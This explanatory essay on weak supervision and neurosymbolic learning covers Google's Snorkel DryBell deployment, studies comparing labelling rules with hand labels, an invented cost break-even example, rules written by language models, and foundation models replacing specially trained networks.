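The best-documented deployment, now several years old, is a system that Google engineers used to build classifiers from labelling rules. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in 2019) describes it. The system finds the rule accuracies that make the rules' observed votes most probable, assuming that the rules err independently. Its tasks included detecting content on a certain topic and references to a category of products. The paper's figures come from benchmark datasets that represent the production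 tasks.

| | Topic | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling rules | 10 | 8 |
| Unlabelled training examples | 684,000 | 6.5 million |
| Hand-labelled development examples | 11,000 | 14,000 |
| Hand labels needed to match the rules | About 80,000 | About 12,000 |
| Gap to the largest hand-labelled set | 4.6 points (175,000 labels) | 5.1 points (50,000 labels) |

The developers used the development examples to write the rules and tune the classifier, so these examples belong in the count. Including them reduces the saving on the topic task to about sevenfold. On the product task there is no saving, because the development set of 14,000 examples was larger than the set of 12,000 labels that the rules replaced. The two sets of hand labels must have differed, though, since a classifier trained directly on the development set scored about 5% lower than the one trained with rules. The figure of 80,000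 for the topic task is probably imprecise, because fewer than 1% of the topic examples were positive and the test set of 11,000 contained only about 95 positives.

The rules drew much of their knowledge from resources Google already had, such as a model that recognises names and a database of facts about the world. With all the rules, the classifiers scored 17.5% and 5% above those trained directly on the development labels. When Bach and colleagues removed the rules that relied on resources too slow or too private for live use, only pattern-matching rules remained, and the scores fell to 14% and 37% below the same baseline. The deployment is therefore good evidence for reusing an organisation's existing resources, some of which had needed training data, but weak evidence for simple rules.

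A third classifier detected events in real time, using 140 existing models and heuristics as labelling rules. It found 58% more events of interest than a version trained on labels that were positive whenever any rule voted yes. This shows the value of weighting the votes, but no version was trained on hand-labelled data for comparison.

### When hand labels catch up

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, found that the success of weak supervision relied heavily on clean validation labels used for tuning. When they trained models directly on those labels instead, weak supervision lost most of its advantage, even with only five examples per class.

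Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the usual benchmarks are too easy. They trained one classifier on clean labels alone and another first on the output of labelling rules and then on the same clean labels, and looked for the number of clean labels at which the rules stopped helping. That number was below 200 on four of six older benchmarks. It was above 1,000 on two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types and product reviews into 31. On a third, finding unfair terms in online contracts, the classifier that had used the rules was still about five points ahead when both had trained on all 200 validation labels.

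For the bank queries, 1,000 labels is only about 13 per type, so the threshold is less impressive than it sounds. The count also excludes about 250 labelled examples that the rule writers consulted for each of the two larger tasks. They needed only 24 for the contracts, but a law graduate student wrote those rules, so expertise, which also costs money, seems to have replaced labels there.

### The full cost

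Most obviously, supplying knowledge takes experts' time. Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, describe curating rules as labour-intensive and warn that automatically learned rules can be brittle or reflect spurious correlations. Supplying knowledge also takes programmers' time. Sinha and colleagues report that neurosymbolic tools are hard to learn and lack user-friendly libraries, and that programmers usually have to write custom code to convert raw data into symbols. Exact logical reasoning can add seconds of computation per training example, and ruling out reasoning shortcuts may require concept labels.

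Rules also need maintenance because they may fail when conditions change, but labels go out of date too. Google had to change its product classifier after widening the category to include accessories and parts. Every example previously labelled as outside the category needed to be relabelled or discarded, and one developer wrote eight rules instead of doing this.

In an invented example, a company needs 20,000 hand labels to train a classifier, or 2,000 if it also has rules. The rules take 50 hours of an expert's time and 20 of a programmer's, at $100 an hour, plus $200 of computation, for a total of $7,200. They avoid 18,000 labels, so they save money if a label costs more than $7,200 / 18,000, or 40 cents. Both versions need the same test set, so its cost doesn't affect the comparison.

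| Invented case | Labels avoided | Cost of the rules | Break-even price per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 18,000 | $7,200 | $0.40 |
| Rules need 10,000 labels for writing and tuning | 10,000 | $7,200 | $0.72 |
| Two years of maintenance at $300 a month | 18,000 | $14,400 | $0.80 |
| The same, with one change that makes all labels obsolete | 36,000 | $14,400 | $0.40 |

The price of a label can matter more than the size of the data saving. In the first version, the company needs a tenth as much data, but at 50 cents a label it saves only $1,800 out of $10,000. If lawyers have to supply the labels at $5 each, it saves $82,800.

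The same calculation applies to physical knowledge, with simulations in place of labels. In Zhang and Liang's tests on Burgers' equation, 757 seconds of pretraining on the equation replaced about 9,000 simulations. If both run on similar hardware, pretraining saves time once a simulation takes more than about a twelfth of a second. This estimate excludes the time to program the physics loss, and calibrating a simulator for a real machine would also require measurements.

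### Rules written by language models

Language models can reduce the work experts do to write labelling rules. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) prompts code-generating models to write the rules, then estimates the rules' accuracies and combines their votes in the usual way. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) gives a model sentences with their correct labels and prompts it for rules that each use at most ten keywords or text patterns. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) generates three kinds of rules, based on the text's surface, structure and meaning. It estimates the precision of the structure and meaning rules on labelled data, and combines the votes using Snorkel, the framework behind Google's system.

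The last two methods still need some labelled examples, so they reduce the need for an expert more than the need for labels. Rules from a single model may also share its errors. They would then give the same wrong labels, like the copied rule in the earlier calculation, and the program would overestimate their accuracy. Using several models, or checking the rules against hand labels, would reduce this risk.

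A language model can also label the examples directly, without rules. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT labelled text as well as or better than paid crowd workers on several tasks. If each label in the invented example cost a tenth of a cent, 18,000 labels would cost $18, which is too little to pay an expert to write rules. The rules would be worth paying for only if they were more accurate than the model, or if the company needed to trace each label to a stated reason.

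Recent applied work combines the two approaches. The system in *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) searches humanitarian documents for the datasets they mention. One model proposes candidates and a large language model checks each in context, a task human reviewers would otherwise do. People still built the test set for the final evaluation. The paper shows a realistic use but doesn't measure how many human labels the method saves. Few field studies have compared their methods with hand labelling as directly as Google's did.

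### Pretrained models in place of specialised training

Pretraining may make much neurosymbolic training unnecessary. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, argue for keeping the explicit program but replacing the specially trained network with a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data. The user prompts the model to identify the symbols in an input, such as the digits in a picture, and the program computes the answer. This needs no labels for the task beyond a few examples in the prompt.

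One study compared the best result from prompting foundation models with the best from two neurosymbolic training systems on five tasks. Training was ahead by 11 points on sums of five handwritten digits, by 25 on handwritten arithmetic and by 31 on identifying plants from their leaves. Prompting was ahead by 15 points on questions about pictures of objects and by 39 on family relationships described in text. Training's lead shrank as the foundation models got larger. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were among those tested, so the lead may have shrunk further.

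Part of that lead came from reasoning shortcuts. Stein and colleagues looked at leaves that only the trained system identified correctly. Human judges found that it had the right intermediate symbols in just 16% of these cases. The plant program uses a leaf's edge, shape and texture, and people could not reliably judge texture from the pictures. The trained networks were also more fragile. Adding 3% noise to the images of handwritten arithmetic cut their accuracy by 21 points, compared with 6 for prompting.

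Another argument from Stein and colleagues is less convincing. The trained network correctly read an ambiguous digit as a 2, while Gemini read it as a 1, and they suggest that the network had memorised the image. But if the image came from the usual test set, the network had never trained on it, and may have learned how people in that collection write their 2s. That would help a system that will read the same people's handwriting.

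Their results also support using explicit rules. As the family-relationship questions required more steps, Gemini with a program stayed accurate, while Gemini reasoning in words became less accurate. Here pretraining replaces the labelled examples for perception, and the program supplies the reasoning. Someone still has to choose the symbols and write the program, which Stein and colleagues consider the main remaining problem.

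The main objection to their argument is that pretrained knowledge also comes from data, so the comparison measures only how many new labels each method needs, not how much data it learns from in total. The number of new labels may be all that matters to a user who only has to supply prompts. The pretraining data may also have included public test images, which would inflate the prompted models' scores.

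Pretrained knowledge can also be wrong, and its errors are harder to find than a faulty labelling rule because they appear only in the model's answers. If a foundation model that is wrong about leaves labels the training data for a smaller model, the smaller model learns the same mistake, and more labels from the same source will reinforce it. Detecting the mistake requires correct answers from another source, such as the human-made test set in the humanitarian project.

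Stein and colleagues accept that specialised fields with little pretraining data may still need training, and recommend fine-tuning a foundation model for them. Machine failure is probably such a field, because failures are rare and, as Braun and colleagues note, privacy and security concerns often prevent companies from sharing their records. Engineers can still model the physics of a worn bearing without those records.
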